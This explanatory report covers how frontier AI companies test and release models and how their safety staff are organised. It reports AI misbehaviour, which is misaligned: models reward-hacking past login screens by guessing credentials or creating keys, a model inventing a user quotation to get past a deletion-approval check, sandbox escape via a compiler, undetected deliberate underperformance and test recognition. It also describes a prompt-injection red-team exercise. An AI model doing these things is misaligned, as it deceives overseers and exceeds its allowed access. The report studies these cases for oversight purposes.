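# Safety work inside frontier AI companies before public release: staffing, responsibility and the limits of self-governance

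## What happens between training a model and releasing it

A frontier developer is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest level of capability. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind are the best known. A model is stored as a very large file of numbers called weights. Training adjusts those numbers until a computer using them can write, program, answer questions and carry out long tasks with software tools. Nobody designs these abilities one by one, so when training ends the company does not know in detail what its model can do. It has to find that out, decide what protections the model needs, and choose whether to release it.

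Companies do most pre-release safety work under self-governance, meaning that each company sets, applies and enforces its own safety rules and no outside body can overrule it. Laws in California and the European Union now regulate parts of the process, but companies still run most of the tests and decide for themselves whether to release a model.

Two groups of employees matter throughout. Safety staff work mainly to find, measure or reduce harm from the company's models. A product team turns a model into a service and is responsible for its launch date, users and revenue. The two groups often want the same thing, since a model that leaks customers' files is bad for business. They are more likely to disagree about how much time to take before release and how many harmless requests a cautious filter should be allowed to block.

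### Three jobs called safety

"Safety" covers three different jobs inside these companies. Long-term alignment research studies how to make AI systems, including future ones more capable than today's, reliably do what people intend. It can take years and may not apply to any particular product. Launch work has a deadline and involves testing the next model and building safeguards, such as misuse filters, monitoring or restricted access, to reduce its risks. Work on abuse and user harm continues for as long as the service runs. Staff write the usage rules, look for people who break them, and act on what they find.

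OpenAI's *An Update on our Voluntary Commitments and Safety Frameworks* (2025) lists separate teams along roughly these lines. Its safety and alignment research teams work on systems that follow human intent, its preparedness team forecasts and measures capabilities that could lead to catastrophe, and its platform safety teams write and enforce usage policies and monitor deployed models. Anthropic's Alignment Science, Frontier Red Team and Safeguards teams fit this division less closely, because Safeguards also tests models against the usage policy with outside experts. A company can be strong at one of these jobs and weak at another, so hiring fifty alignment researchers may not improve the tests on next month's model.

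### Training, and first use inside the company

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 on 1 September 2026. It is a convenient example to follow because Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for it runs to more than 200 pages. Anthropic offers the same weights to everybody as Fable 5.1 and to vetted users as Mythos 5.1, which has looser safeguards.

Training starts with pretraining, in which the model learns from a huge amount of web text, other datasets and material generated by other models. Post-training then shapes it into an assistant, partly through reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and a grader rewards the attempts that succeed. Research and engineering teams do this work. Product teams want them to produce a model that is better or cheaper than the last one. Fable 5.1, for example, matched or beat its predecessor on coding benchmarks at roughly half the cost per task.

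Safety problems can begin during training, well before any formal safety test. Some of Anthropic's training tasks showed the model a login screen but gave it no password, then rewarded attempts that got around the screen by guessing common credentials or creating new access keys. Staff noticed this while reading transcripts during the run. They built a separate test, in which every Claude model in service tried to guess its way in every time, and Mythos 5.1 tried something more drastic in about a fifth of attempts. An audit then found that around half of the computer-use training tasks either rewarded cheating or left room for it. Anthropic removed those tasks from future runs, which helps later models more than the one already trained on them. Staff had checked the tasks beforehand, but with older models that weren't capable enough to find the loopholes.

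During training, the company saves snapshots, which are copies of the model at different stages, and keeps a "helpful-only" version without safeguards. Testers start on these before the final model exists. This saves time, but some results come from a slightly different model than the one customers get.

A company's own staff and systems also start using the model, often before any public release. This is called internal deployment, and it is valuable in its own right. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), on the successor models of November, credits them with helping its engineers complete software migrations that were otherwise infeasible. Internal deployment lets product teams test the model with demanding users, but it concerns security and alignment teams because the model is working on the company's own code before testing has ended.

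OpenAI tightened this step for GPT-6 Astra, which it released two days after Fable 5.1. OpenAI's agents (models that act through software tools) had broken into the model-sharing site Hugging Face during a test that summer, and Astra's hacking ability required protections even inside the company. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes alignment tests that could block internal use, an initial period of restricted access, and monitoring that pages a human who can stop the work. OpenAI paused jobs that did not meet the new rules until they did.

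When Anthropic monitored internal use of Fable 5.1, it found the model working around restrictions in fewer than 0.01% of the outputs it checked. In one case, a deletion required the user's explicit approval, and the model made up a quotation from the user. Anthropic interprets such cases as attempts to finish the assigned task, not to pursue an independent goal. This interpretation is plausible, but Anthropic also wants to release the model.

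### Tests for dangerous abilities and for misbehaviour

Companies test a model for dangerous abilities to see whether it has reached a capability threshold, the level at which the company's safety framework calls for stronger safeguards. A safety framework is a company's published rules on which capabilities it tests for, which safeguards they call for and who decides. Anthropic has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches the lower one if it can significantly help someone with, say, an undergraduate science degree to make and use a weapon capable of catastrophic damage. It reaches the higher one if it can replace the few world-leading specialists whom a well-funded team would otherwise have to recruit.

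Testers combine automated exams with red-teaming, in which people play the attacker and try to get dangerous help from the model, and with uplift trials, which measure how much further people get with the model than without it. On two automated virology tasks, Mythos 5.1 scored 0.81 and 0.87, above the 0.80 that Anthropic had marked as notable. Among the human experts, two chemists rated the model's help as comparable to a knowledgeable specialist's, while a third gave it zero out of four; the biologists' median score was two. Anthropic concluded that it could not be fully confident whether the model passes the lower threshold, treated the model as if it does, and judged that it falls short of the higher one.

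So the test results inform a judgement rather than replace it. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* states that the company's automated tests measure stand-ins for the real danger, and that a single round of testing gives a lower bound on what a model can do, because users may later find better ways to draw out its abilities. In some cases, OpenAI has assumed that a model had crossed a threshold when it could not rule this out.

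Specialist teams evaluate a model between training and release. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI hiring senior preparedness lead as AI safety scrutiny grows* (2025) reports that OpenAI wanted someone to lead its team and run the technical strategy and execution of its framework for severe risks. A product team wants to know early whether a model has crossed a risk threshold, since that changes what it can sell and to whom.

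Alignment teams test whether models misbehave by lying, cheating on tasks, ignoring limits or escaping a sandbox (a sealed-off computing environment). For Fable 5.1, Anthropic generated tens of thousands of test transcripts, used other models to screen them, and had experts read hundreds. OpenAI ran Astra through a simulation of more than 54,000 of its own coding tasks. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra drew about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour in this simulation as the previous model.

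A weakness of all such tests is that a model may recognise it is being tested. OpenAI also found that Astra could deliberately underperform, when testers instructed it to, without its monitors noticing. A good score from a model that can do this is less reliable than the same score from a weaker model.

### Safeguards and outside testers

Some safeguards are built into the model by training it to refuse. The most important safeguards outside the model are classifiers, smaller programs that check requests and answers and intervene when they detect, for example, weapons work. In Fable 5.1, a triggered classifier passes the request to an older Claude model. Safeguards teams build these systems with security engineers. The product team has an interest in limiting false alarms, because each one gives a customer a worse answer to a legitimate request.

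At the launch of Fable 5 in June, Dianne Penn, a head of product management at Anthropic, called the company "deliberately more conservative" and accepted that some legitimate scientific and security work would go to the weaker model (Axios, *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use*, 2026). Anthropic reduced false alarms in the successor, Fable 5.1, but kept a wide safety margin. Caution also costs money. OpenAI now monitors everything Astra does with tools for outside customers, which takes significant computing power.

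One safeguard can also weaken another. Gray Swan, a company that attacks AI systems on commission, built a tool for prompt injection, which means hiding instructions in material that a model reads while it works. In a deliberately harsh coding test, 57% of the tool's attacks on Fable 5.1 succeeded. But the hacking classifier had sent about 64% of the requests to the older model, and every successful attack came through that model, with none among the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself. Another safeguard, which inspects incoming material, reduced the overall success rate to 13%.

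Gray Swan and METR are external testers, organisations outside the company that examine a model or the company's safety claims. METR, a research group that measures what AI systems can do on their own, tested whether Mythos 5.1 could speed up AI research. Anthropic ran most of its tests in-house, but outside results also feed into its launch decision. One partner found that Fable 5.1, in one of thousands of trials, had used a compiler to read files outside its sandbox. The partner then searched its records and found that Fable 5, which was already on sale, had done the same. Anthropic rated the incident as minor but acknowledged that outside evaluators, not its own tests, had caught this and other recent cases.

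Outside testing adds risks when the model's hacking safeguards are turned down. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, Anthropic asks every organisation that tests its unreleased models in that state to commit to a set of safe practices. Selected customers also get early access, and Anthropic published feedback from some who had run their own tests on Fable 5. A product team wants that feedback for reasons that have little to do with safety, and it needs both the testing organisations and the customers to finish before launch day.

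### The card, the decision and the launch

The developer presents its results in a system card, a report published with the model that covers its tests, risks and safeguards. Research, safeguards and legal staff all contribute, and the product team needs it ready by release day. That deadline is tight enough that some errors are missed. OpenAI, for example, corrected Astra's scores on a health test nearly three weeks after release because it had set up the test incorrectly. Anthropic also publishes periodic risk reports that cover all its models together.

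The release decision is the formal choice to release, delay, restrict or cancel a model, and a particular person or body is responsible for it. At OpenAI, a group of internal safety leaders makes a recommendation. Under the *Preparedness Framework*, company leadership can approve or reject it, with oversight from a board committee. The product team wants approval, or at least a firm date. Restricting the model is often the practical middle course, as with Fable and Mythos.

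After launch, the work passes largely to the people who handle abuse. They watch for misuse, suspend accounts, and share what they learn with the teams working on the next model. Anthropic updates its usage policy and classifiers based on how people use its models. Under its incident plan, OpenAI takes reports from automated monitors, employees, users, regulators and the press. Product teams want this work done quickly and with few wrongful bans.

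### What the developer knows and others do not

At each of these steps, the developer sees more than anyone else. It holds the weights, the training records, the snapshots, the version without safeguards and the transcripts of internal use. A customer or an academic gets only the finished product, behind its filters, and an accompanying document. No outsider could have spotted the login-screen problem from the product alone, because tracing it required access to the training run.

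The best practical argument for self-governance is that the people able to find a fault quickly already work at the company, while an outside inspector would need access to closely guarded weights, a lot of computing power and scarce expertise before doing anything useful. The same facts make self-governance hard to check, since the company chooses the tests, interprets the results and decides what to publish. Anthropic withheld parts of a report on sabotage risk from Claude Opus 4.6, saying they could help wrongdoers or reveal trade secrets. Its technical staff could read the full text, and it planned to show the withheld passages to some outside reviewers. Both reasons for withholding text are reasonable, but readers of the public version can't tell whether a given passage was removed for those reasons or because it would embarrass the company.

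In August 2026, Anthropic had its own model, Claude, review a company-wide risk report, and then published the criticisms. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the review described one section as "more reassuring than the full record supports" and objected that Anthropic had blacked out an entire incident that was among the most informative about the model's alignment. Anthropic called the criticisms fair. It deserves credit for publishing them, but the public learned of the report's flaws only because the company chose to disclose them.

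The developer's advantage has limits. Outsiders caught the sandbox incident, and OpenAI concedes that nobody can fully study nuclear weapons risk without access to classified information. External testers could narrow the gap, and so could internal audit, a unit that is independent of the teams it checks and reports to the board on whether controls work.

### Where safety frameworks came from

Published rules at least give outsiders a standard to hold a company to. METR proposed the idea in 2023, and Anthropic adopted the first such framework that September under the name Responsible Scaling Policy. OpenAI (2023) followed on 18 December with a Preparedness Framework. OpenAI deliberately avoided the word "scaling", arguing that better algorithms can make a model's abilities jump without a large increase in its size.

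Governments then helped spread the practice. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish frameworks, and four more joined later. By December 2025, METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counted twelve that had done so. Nine of the twelve frameworks set capability thresholds, and nine gave conditions for halting a release. All twelve addressed accountability, though it is easy for a company to write that it intends to be accountable. California has since passed a law requiring large developers to publish a framework.

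On paper, then, the path from training to release is orderly, and the companies describe it in some detail. They say much less about who does the work, how many of those people are on launch tests rather than long-term research, who makes the decisions, and whether a safety team's objection can delay a launch. Fable 5.2 came out ten weeks after Fable 5.1, which raises the question of whether staff have time to do the job properly. It is also unclear who outside the company could tell if someone skipped a test or misread a result.

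## Theory: what research on organisations and competition predicts

A company that polices itself faces pressure from its rivals and from its own launch schedule. Economists and philosophers have modelled how rivalry affects caution, and accident investigators have documented how schedule pressure affects the engineers whose job is to object. Most of this research predates today's AI companies, but it gives a fairly precise idea of what to look for in them.

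### A race in which caution costs speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models n teams racing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and µ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest score, c − s, wins, so each increase in safety lowers a team's score by the same amount. Once a team has won, the risk of disaster depends only on that team's safety level. Its AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

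A team gets a payoff of 1 if it wins and its AI works, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival's AI works, where e is enmity. At e = 0 a team doesn't mind who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. Between companies, enmity can be mostly the money a company loses by coming second. The number µ measures how much capability matters compared with skimping on safety. When µ is large, differences in capability outweigh anything a team could gain by skimping.

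Suppose two companies have µ = 1 and e = 1, and neither knows anyone's capability, including its own. Both start at complete safety, each with a 50% chance of winning. If one lowers s from 1 to 0.99, its chance of winning rises by about one percentage point, which is worth about 0.01 to it. It also takes on a 1% risk of disaster in the half of cases where it would have won anyway, an expected loss of 0.005. The gain is twice the loss, so it makes the cut, and its rival has the same incentive. They stop at s = 0.5, where the gain and loss from another small cut are equal. This is a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no player gains by moving alone. The chance of disaster is now 50%. Each company still has a 50% chance of winning, but its expected payoff has halved from 0.5 to 0.25.

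The general formulas depend on what the companies know. In the table, x is a company's own capability and Δ is the leader's margin over the runner-up.

| What each company knows | Safety level it chooses | Chance of disaster | Holds while | Chance of disaster at higher µ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | µ/(en) | 1 − µ/(en) | µ < en | 0 |
| Only its own | x/(en − e + 1) | 1 − nµ/[(n + 1)(en − e + 1)] | µ < en − e + 1 | (en − e + 1)ⁿ/[(n + 1)µⁿ] |
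| Everybody's | Δ/e, for the leader | 1 − µ/[e(n + 1)] | µ < e | 1 − µ/[e(n + 1)] + (µ − e)ⁿ⁺¹/[e(n + 1)µⁿ] |

Putting numbers in shows how much each assumption matters:

| What each company knows | Two companies, µ = 1, e = 1 | Same, but e = 0.5 | Same, but µ = 2 | Same, but five companies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 50% | 0% | 0% | 80% |
| Only its own | 67% | 56% | 33% | 83% |
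| Everybody's | 67% | 42% | 42% | 83% |

Self-governance can succeed in the model, since companies may choose complete safety without being forced to if coming second is tolerable or if skimping on safety gains them little speed. The bad results come from assuming a single large prize, a strict trade-off between speed and care, and no way to make a binding agreement. Each of these assumptions can be challenged. Anthropic and OpenAI released flagship models two days apart in September 2026, and neither launch ended the race. Care also has commercial benefits, because customers don't want an agent that deletes their files. Unlike the companies in the model, real developers also don't know exactly how much risk they are taking.

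Surprisingly, companies in the model take more risk when they know more about capabilities, because a leader with a rival close behind skimps on safety to stay ahead. Other models give different results. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) reports that Fudenberg and Koh find that hidden capabilities make a slower pace harder to sustain. In Gan's own model, labs slow down when they all publish their capability findings at once, because none of them can get ahead. These results concern information about capabilities, so they are not an argument against publishing safety results.

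Gan's model is more useful for judging what one careful company can achieve. Three labs choose how much computing power to use for capability research, while their safety effort stays fixed. When they race, they take 18 months to get from AI that automates machine learning engineering to AI that outdoes human scientists in every field, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. If all three follow the same rule on computing power for capability research, the transition takes 69 months and the chance of catastrophe falls to 4.1%. If only one lab adopts the slower pace, its rivals slow down somewhat, but not as much, and the industry gets only part of the benefit.

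I would not lean on these percentages.

Gan took the 18 months and the 75% from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and then set the strength of competition so that racing labs would behave as assumed. The finding that restraint by a single lab has only a weak effect is more reliable, because it follows from rivals keeping most of their reasons to hurry.

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models two firms that choose their speed at every moment while safety knowledge advances at a fixed rate. When the hazard is low, racing is an equilibrium, and no equilibrium in which firms respond only to the current state keeps two tied firms at a slower pace permanently. Voluntary restraint therefore fails where the danger looks tolerable. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) argues more optimistically that self-interest could lead countries to a moratorium, but governments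 can bind their companies in ways that companies cannot bind each other.

### Engineers who do not answer for the schedule

All these models treat a company as a single player. In practice, a release decision results from an argument between people with different jobs. The best-documented case of such an argument going wrong is the loss of the space shuttle Columbia. Foam from its fuel tank hit the wing during launch, and the shuttle broke up on its return in February 2003, killing all seven astronauts. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) blamed NASA's culture and structure as much as the foam.

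NASA's safety offices depended largely on the shuttle programme for money, and a programme's budget affected how much safety work it could "buy". One official at Johnson Space Center worked for the centre, the programme and headquarters at once, so he had to give an independent opinion of work that was partly his own. The programme manager, who was responsible for the shuttle's overall safety, had a safety staff of one person.

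Foam had struck shuttles for 22 years, and managers had come to see it as a maintenance problem. When engineers asked for pictures of Columbia in orbit, managers refused, so the engineers had to prove the danger without the evidence they needed. Their 40-minute briefing was cut to a three-minute item at the management meeting. Safety staff sat in the relevant groups but were "largely silent", according to the accident investigation board.

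A safety office can look independent on an organisation chart for years without being able to stop anything. After the Challenger accident in 1986, a commission called for an independent safety office at NASA. NASA created one but left much of the funding with the programmes, and government auditors pointed this out in 1990.

The board therefore asked for a technical authority that would control the technical standards, be the only body able to grant exceptions to them, decide what counts as an anomaly, and independently verify launch readiness. Headquarters would fund it directly, and it would have no responsibility for schedule or cost. "The programme should not be deciding its own margins," board member Stephen Turcotte said, as Warwick reported for FlightGlobal.

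Two comparisons supported the idea. The US Navy's reactor programme, which separates technical authority from programme management, had run for more than 5,500 reactor-years without a reactor accident. The Aerospace Corporation, which independently checks Air Force launches, cited a failure rate of 2.9% for those launches, against 14.6% for commercial ones. The launch figures are weak evidence, because the two groups may differ in many ways besides the checking. The Navy also has more time than AI companies do. The director of its reactor programme serves for at least eight years, while Anthropic replaced Fable 5.1 after ten weeks.

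Researchers disagree about how far good organisation can prevent accidents. High-reliability theory holds that well-designed, well-managed organisations can compensate for human error and avoid catastrophes even with dangerous technology. The sociologist Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that some systems are so complex that failures will interact in ways nobody foresaw, whatever the managers do. The board drew on both views, wanting NASA to behave as if accidents were preventable and warning that extra layers of protection add complexity. Gray Swan's attacks on Fable 5.1 succeeded only through the older backup model, a small example of this added complexity.

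### When the regulator relies on the company

An outside regulator doesn't guarantee independent oversight if it relies on the company's own employees. Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed within five months in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had certified both. According to Good Morning America, the FAA delegates some certification work to manufacturers under a programme that Congress mandated. Some Boeing employees acted for the FAA while Boeing paid their salaries.

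A House committee investigated the Boeing 737 Max for 18 months and found "inherent conflicts of interest". Business Jet Traveler describes one of several cases, in which an employee with delegated authority raised concerns inside Boeing in 2016 but did not relay them to the FAA, and the design did not change enough. Boeing also withheld information that no rule required it to share. The FAA sometimes overruled its own experts, according to Plane & Pilot's *House Transportation Committee Slams Boeing And FAA In 737 Max Debacle*.

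The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *After 18-Month Investigation, Chairs DeFazio and Larsen Release Final Committee Report* (2020) blamed Boeing's engineers, its management and "grossly insufficient oversight by the FAA". The report is not neutral, because the committee's majority staff wrote it while lawmakers were pushing to reform certification. Still, the chairman, Peter DeFazio, described the central problem well when he called Boeing's aircraft "compliant and not safe". A frontier developer could likewise follow its safety framework exactly and still release a dangerous model if the framework requires the wrong tests.

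### Three lines of defence, and an audit nobody has tried

Banks and other large firms often divide risk control into three lines of defence so that no team assesses its own work. Operating teams take the risks and run the everyday controls. A separate risk function sets limits and challenges those teams, and internal audit checks both.

Safety staff at frontier developers don't fit neatly into this scheme. Anthropic's Safeguards team, for instance, helps build the misuse filters, which is operating work, but it also tests models against the usage policy, which is closer to a risk function.

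The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six AI and chip companies signed in September 2026, closely resembles the three lines. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists its four layers: internal controls, an internal team that checks them, an external auditor and an independent board committee. The accord is voluntary and has no penalties. It sets no limit on speed, so in Gan's model it does not slow the race, although its audits could reduce risk by improving safety work.

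Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025), in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, work out what the audit part would involve. They identify four choices:

| Choice | Options | Main trade-off |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | The model; the systems around it, such as access controls and monitoring; governance, such as who can override a release gate | Model audits give the most direct evidence but go out of date fastest and can hold up releases. Governance audits are cheaper and last longer but can miss technical failures |
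| Sourcing | Employees; employees with outside specialists; an outside firm | Employees know the systems and keep secrets inside, but outsiders may doubt their verdict. An outside firm looks more independent but needs sensitive data and may want to sell the company other services |
| Frequency | Yearly; two to four times a year; after an incident; continuous and automated | Frequent audits stay current but take time from the teams under review. Automated ones need heavy investment |
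| Access | Policies and organisation charts; procedures; interviews and incident records; weights, logs and test results | More access allows firmer conclusions and creates more security risk |

They favour a chief audit executive inside the company who can call in outside specialists. On the scope of audits, they cite the credit agency Equifax. In 2017 it had risk registers and incident policies but failed to patch known vulnerabilities that attackers then used, so an audit that covered only the policies would have missed the problem.

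Timing is a harder problem for internal audit. Gomez and colleagues cite an average of roughly 110 days between major model releases, so a yearly audit would miss about two launches out of three. Even a rapid review takes six to eight weeks, which is most of the time between Fable 5.1 and Fable 5.2. Internal audit is therefore better for checking things that change slowly, such as who can overrule whom and whether the logs are complete, than for judging whether next month's model is safe.

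A company can give outside auditors partial access. OpenAI gave Apollo Research, an external tester, limited and temporary access to two models' internal reasoning so that it could look for deception. But auditors who can't see interviews or incident records can judge only whether a control looks right on paper, as NASA's controls often did.

This design has no track record yet. In late 2025, Gomez and colleagues saw little evidence that anyone was checking whole companies rather than particular models and security systems. In-house auditors could also end up in the same position as NASA's safety staff if they come from the safety teams and review controls they helped to build, so the paper suggests a cooling-off period.

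### The case for letting companies govern themselves

The case for self-governance starts with the fact that the people who understand a new model best work for the company that trained it. They can change a test in an afternoon, while a legislature may need years to change a rule. Boeing's engineers had the same advantages over the FAA, but expertise helps the public only if the experts can speak up and someone has to listen.

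Reputation gives companies a reason to heed safety concerns. At the signing of the accord, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said that "Safety is how trust is earned". Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, would delay the company's stock market listing until it could "make confident safety decisions". Companies selling to banks and hospitals have a lot to lose from a public failure. But customers punish only the failures they can see, so skipping a test doesn't hurt a company's reputation if no harm follows. Even a strong interest in avoiding visible failures is not always enough to prevent them, as Boeing's crashes show.

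Liability, the duty to pay for harm, works on the same principle with larger sums. Armstrong and colleagues leave it out, but it is easy to add to their model. If a company that causes a disaster must pay a penalty equal to the full value of winning safely, both companies in the two-company example choose complete safety. But in that example a disaster already leaves the company with nothing, so it could not pay the penalty. Liability should therefore work better for ordinary harms, which the company survives and can pay for, than for catastrophes.

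Self-governance can also be a step towards firmer rules. The accord mentions possible future laws, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called the accord only "a start". Companies can try out rules that a legislature later adopts, provided they report honestly which ones failed.

### What to look for

If the race models are right, companies will test for less time when rivals launch close together, and they will write exceptions into their safety frameworks that apply when a competitor does less. When one company slows down, the others would slow down only partly or not at all. Shorter testing alone would not prove the models right, because automation also makes tests faster. It would count against the models if testing periods stayed the same length during a month with many launches.

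The Columbia findings suggest that safety objections are likely to delay a launch only rarely when the people responsible for it also fund the safety staff and grant exceptions, and that exceptions that did no harm are likely to become routine. It also matters whether the burden of proof falls on those who want to release the model or those who want to wait when the evidence is unclear.

The Boeing case suggests that outsiders will learn of serious concerns late, through leaks, lawsuits or accidents, after employees have raised them internally. According to high-reliability theory, healthy organisations report their small failures, so a company that discloses twenty incidents may be healthier than one that discloses two.

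If self-governance works, companies will sometimes delay or cancel a release even though it hurts their business and no outsider is forcing them to, and external testers will rarely find serious problems that the company missed. A company that has never cancelled a release is harder to judge, because its staff may have fixed every fault in time or may have stopped objecting.

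## Staff counts: where safety teams sit and how large they are

NASA had very few safety staff, and they depended for funding on the programme they were supposed to check. At a frontier AI developer, it also matters who the safety teams work for and how many people they have. Reporting lines are fairly clear at OpenAI but mostly unclear at its rivals, and good staff numbers are scarce for all of them.

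### What companies answer when someone asks

The most direct attempt to count safety staff is a survey in the *AI Safety Index* (2026) from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology. The institute asked companies to list the teams that focus mainly on technical safety research and to separate immediate product safety from longer-term research. It also asked for the approximate number of researchers and research engineers, with each person counted once, under their main team. Five companies responded.

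| Company | Safety teams or projects it named | Leaders it named | Technical staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Preparedness; dangerous capability evaluations; alignment evaluations; oversight and control; automating alignment; faithfulness and anti-scheming; two interpretability groups | Johannes Heidecke (safety systems), Mia Glaese (alignment) | No figure |
| Anthropic | Alignment science; interpretability; frontier red team; safeguards; "and more" | None | No figure |
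| Google DeepMind | No entry | None | No figure |
| Meta | A preparedness, red-teaming and alignment team; an AI security team | None | No figure |
| Z.ai | Safety Center | None | "10+" |

(Interpretability researchers study what happens inside a model. Scheming means that a model hides its aims from the people who run it.)

Z.ai, a Chinese developer, was the only company to give a number. Its ten or more people work on immediate product safety, such as filters. The other companies may have left the answer blank to keep rivals from knowing where their researchers work, so the blanks don't prove that their teams are small. But secrecy can't fully explain OpenAI's blank, because one of its directors gave a staff figure in open court that May.

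OpenAI's answer also went out of date quickly. The institute stopped collecting evidence on 3 June and published in July, when news broke that Heidecke was leaving and that OpenAI had reorganised its safety teams.

### OpenAI: safety inside research

Those teams now belong to the research organisation. According to *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* (Stan, 2026), Mark Chen, the chief research officer, told staff in a memo that the teams would report to Glaese. Glaese, who had been vice-president of research and head of alignment, became vice-president of research and safety. Saachi Jain took over from Heidecke as interim head of safety systems and reports to Glaese. OpenAI had put its safety organisation under a research leader once before, less than two years earlier.

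In August, an OpenAI spokesperson said that research leaders for cybersecurity, for biological and chemical risks, and for AI self-improvement (models helping to build better models) all report to Jain (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*). The company was responding to a Financial Times report that it had disbanded its preparedness team, which it denied, but nobody disputes this division of the work.

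In a passage that WIRED published, Chen's memo linked the rising demands on safety to faster model training and release cycles that "have come down greatly". When little time separates training from launch, it helps to have safety staff working next to the people who train the model. They can test early snapshots and fix a fault in the training itself instead of covering it with a filter later. Anthropic's staff spotted the login-screen problem this way, during training.

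The drawback is that one executive is now responsible for both research progress and safety. If the two conflict, Glaese can decide between them before anybody outside the research organisation hears about it. This conflict of interest is milder than NASA's, because OpenAI did not put safety under the product team. But a head of research also wants the next model finished, and would have to explain any delay to colleagues.

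Dividing the work by subject lets a lead who knows biology follow a risk from the first test to the finished safeguard, and staff know whom to call. Constantin objects that no single team now has an overview of all the work.

That could matter for risks that cross subjects. In its survey answers, OpenAI gave the example of a model that is very good at hacking, can work alone for long periods and tends to sabotage research. Such a model might succeed at sabotaging research inside the company, although none of these traits would be enough by itself. Under the new structure, the cybersecurity lead would see the hacking scores, while other people would test for autonomy and the tendency to sabotage. Jain's office should combine these results, so spotting such a risk depends heavily on how much time Jain has to compare them.

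### Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

Anthropic mixes safety work with model development even more thoroughly. According to its *Alignment* page, the Alignment team builds methods, training environments and datasets that make Claude helpful, honest and harmless, and shapes the assistant's persona. The same team then tests whether the model stays honest and harmless. According to the *Societal Impacts* page, another group studies how Claude affects people's wellbeing, reasoning and relationships, and turns its findings into new tests and product changes.

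A tester at Anthropic who finds a fault may therefore sit near a colleague who can fix it that week. But the team also partly assesses its own work, which the three lines of defence are meant to prevent. People who designed a training method will tend to test for the failures they already had in mind. Anthropic's survey answer lists teams but not their leaders, so it doesn't show whether these teams report to one safety executive or share a manager only at the top of the company.

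Google DeepMind has full-time safety researchers, including an interpretability team, but its reporting lines are the least clear of the three leading companies'. The Future of Life Institute recommends that it appoint an executive risk officer. DeepMind is also part of a much larger company, whose existing sales organisation sells the Gemini models, so some of the commercial pressure comes from outside the laboratory. This distance can protect researchers from sales targets, but it can also leave them with little say over how the model is used after they hand it over.

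Meta said that preparedness, red-teaming and alignment sit in one team inside Meta Superintelligence Labs, the unit that builds its models. It listed AI security separately. A single team reduces handovers and makes it clear who should act, but someone with a different boss is also less likely to disagree.

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, did not return the survey, and the institute found "no evidence of a meaningful safety team" there. Mentat's *Safety's rounding error*, a short analysis of staffing at four companies, cites reports of two or three people. Even if the true number is several times larger, a team of that size could not do the work that Anthropic's system card describes. It would have to skip tests, buy them from outsiders or rely on engineers whose main job is something else. For comparison, xAI was advertising 27 jobs in March for people to produce and label training data.

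### The 3.4% figure

The most quoted number for the whole industry comes from Bloomberg columnist Parmy Olson. *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don't* (Olson, March 2026) says that the people who work on making AI safe might all fit on one transatlantic flight. Mentat's underlying figures are roughly 373 full-time safety staff out of more than 11,000 employees at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, or 3.4%.

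Olson calls the count "a rough estimate", and Mentat notes that the method is undisclosed and the term "safety role" is undefined. A count that also includes red-teamers, policy writers and people who investigate abusive accounts can easily be several times as large as one that includes only alignment researchers.

The average may conceal a higher share of safety staff at OpenAI than at the other three companies. Olson's earlier column, *Anthropic has roughly 2,000 employees* (2026), gives Anthropic's size in February and puts OpenAI's workforce at double that, or about 4,000. Mentat puts OpenAI's safety staff at around 200. If that figure went into the total of 373, OpenAI accounted for more than half of the safety staff, and they made up 5% of its workforce. The other three companies together had about 173 safety staff among some 7,000 employees, or 2.5%.

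Subtracting two or three people for xAI leaves about 170 for Anthropic and Google DeepMind combined. An even split would give each 85, which is a little over 4% of Anthropic's staff. Anthropic, which told the institute it began as a safety research lab, would then have a smaller share of safety staff than OpenAI. That is possible, but it seems more likely that the count left out people Anthropic would include, such as those who train Claude to be harmless.

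Olson also compares safety staffing with "the money going into making their systems more powerful", but the headcount doesn't support that claim, because salaries are only part of what AI research costs and computing power is a large part of the rest. Safety staff can also be expensive. OpenAI advertised its head of preparedness job at up to $555,000 a year and filled it in February with somebody from Anthropic, as Tang reports in *OpenAI fills safety job listed at US$555,000 with Anthropic hire*. That hire moved one person from a rival to OpenAI's safety staff, so the four-company total didn't change.

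Despite these limitations, it is probably true that only a small share of employees work mainly on safety. Even if the count missed half of the relevant people, the true share would be about 7% instead of 3.4%. We can't tell from this whether either share is too small, because nobody has shown what share a frontier developer needs. That must depend on how many models it releases and how dangerous they are.

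### About 200 people at OpenAI

Zico Kolter, who chairs the safety and security committee of OpenAI's board, testified in May 2026 that about 200 people work on safety at the company. He was testifying in the case between Elon Musk and Sam Altman over OpenAI's future. His figure, reported in Hayden Field's live coverage for The Verge, *About 200 people work on safety at OpenAI* (2026), is the best single one available.

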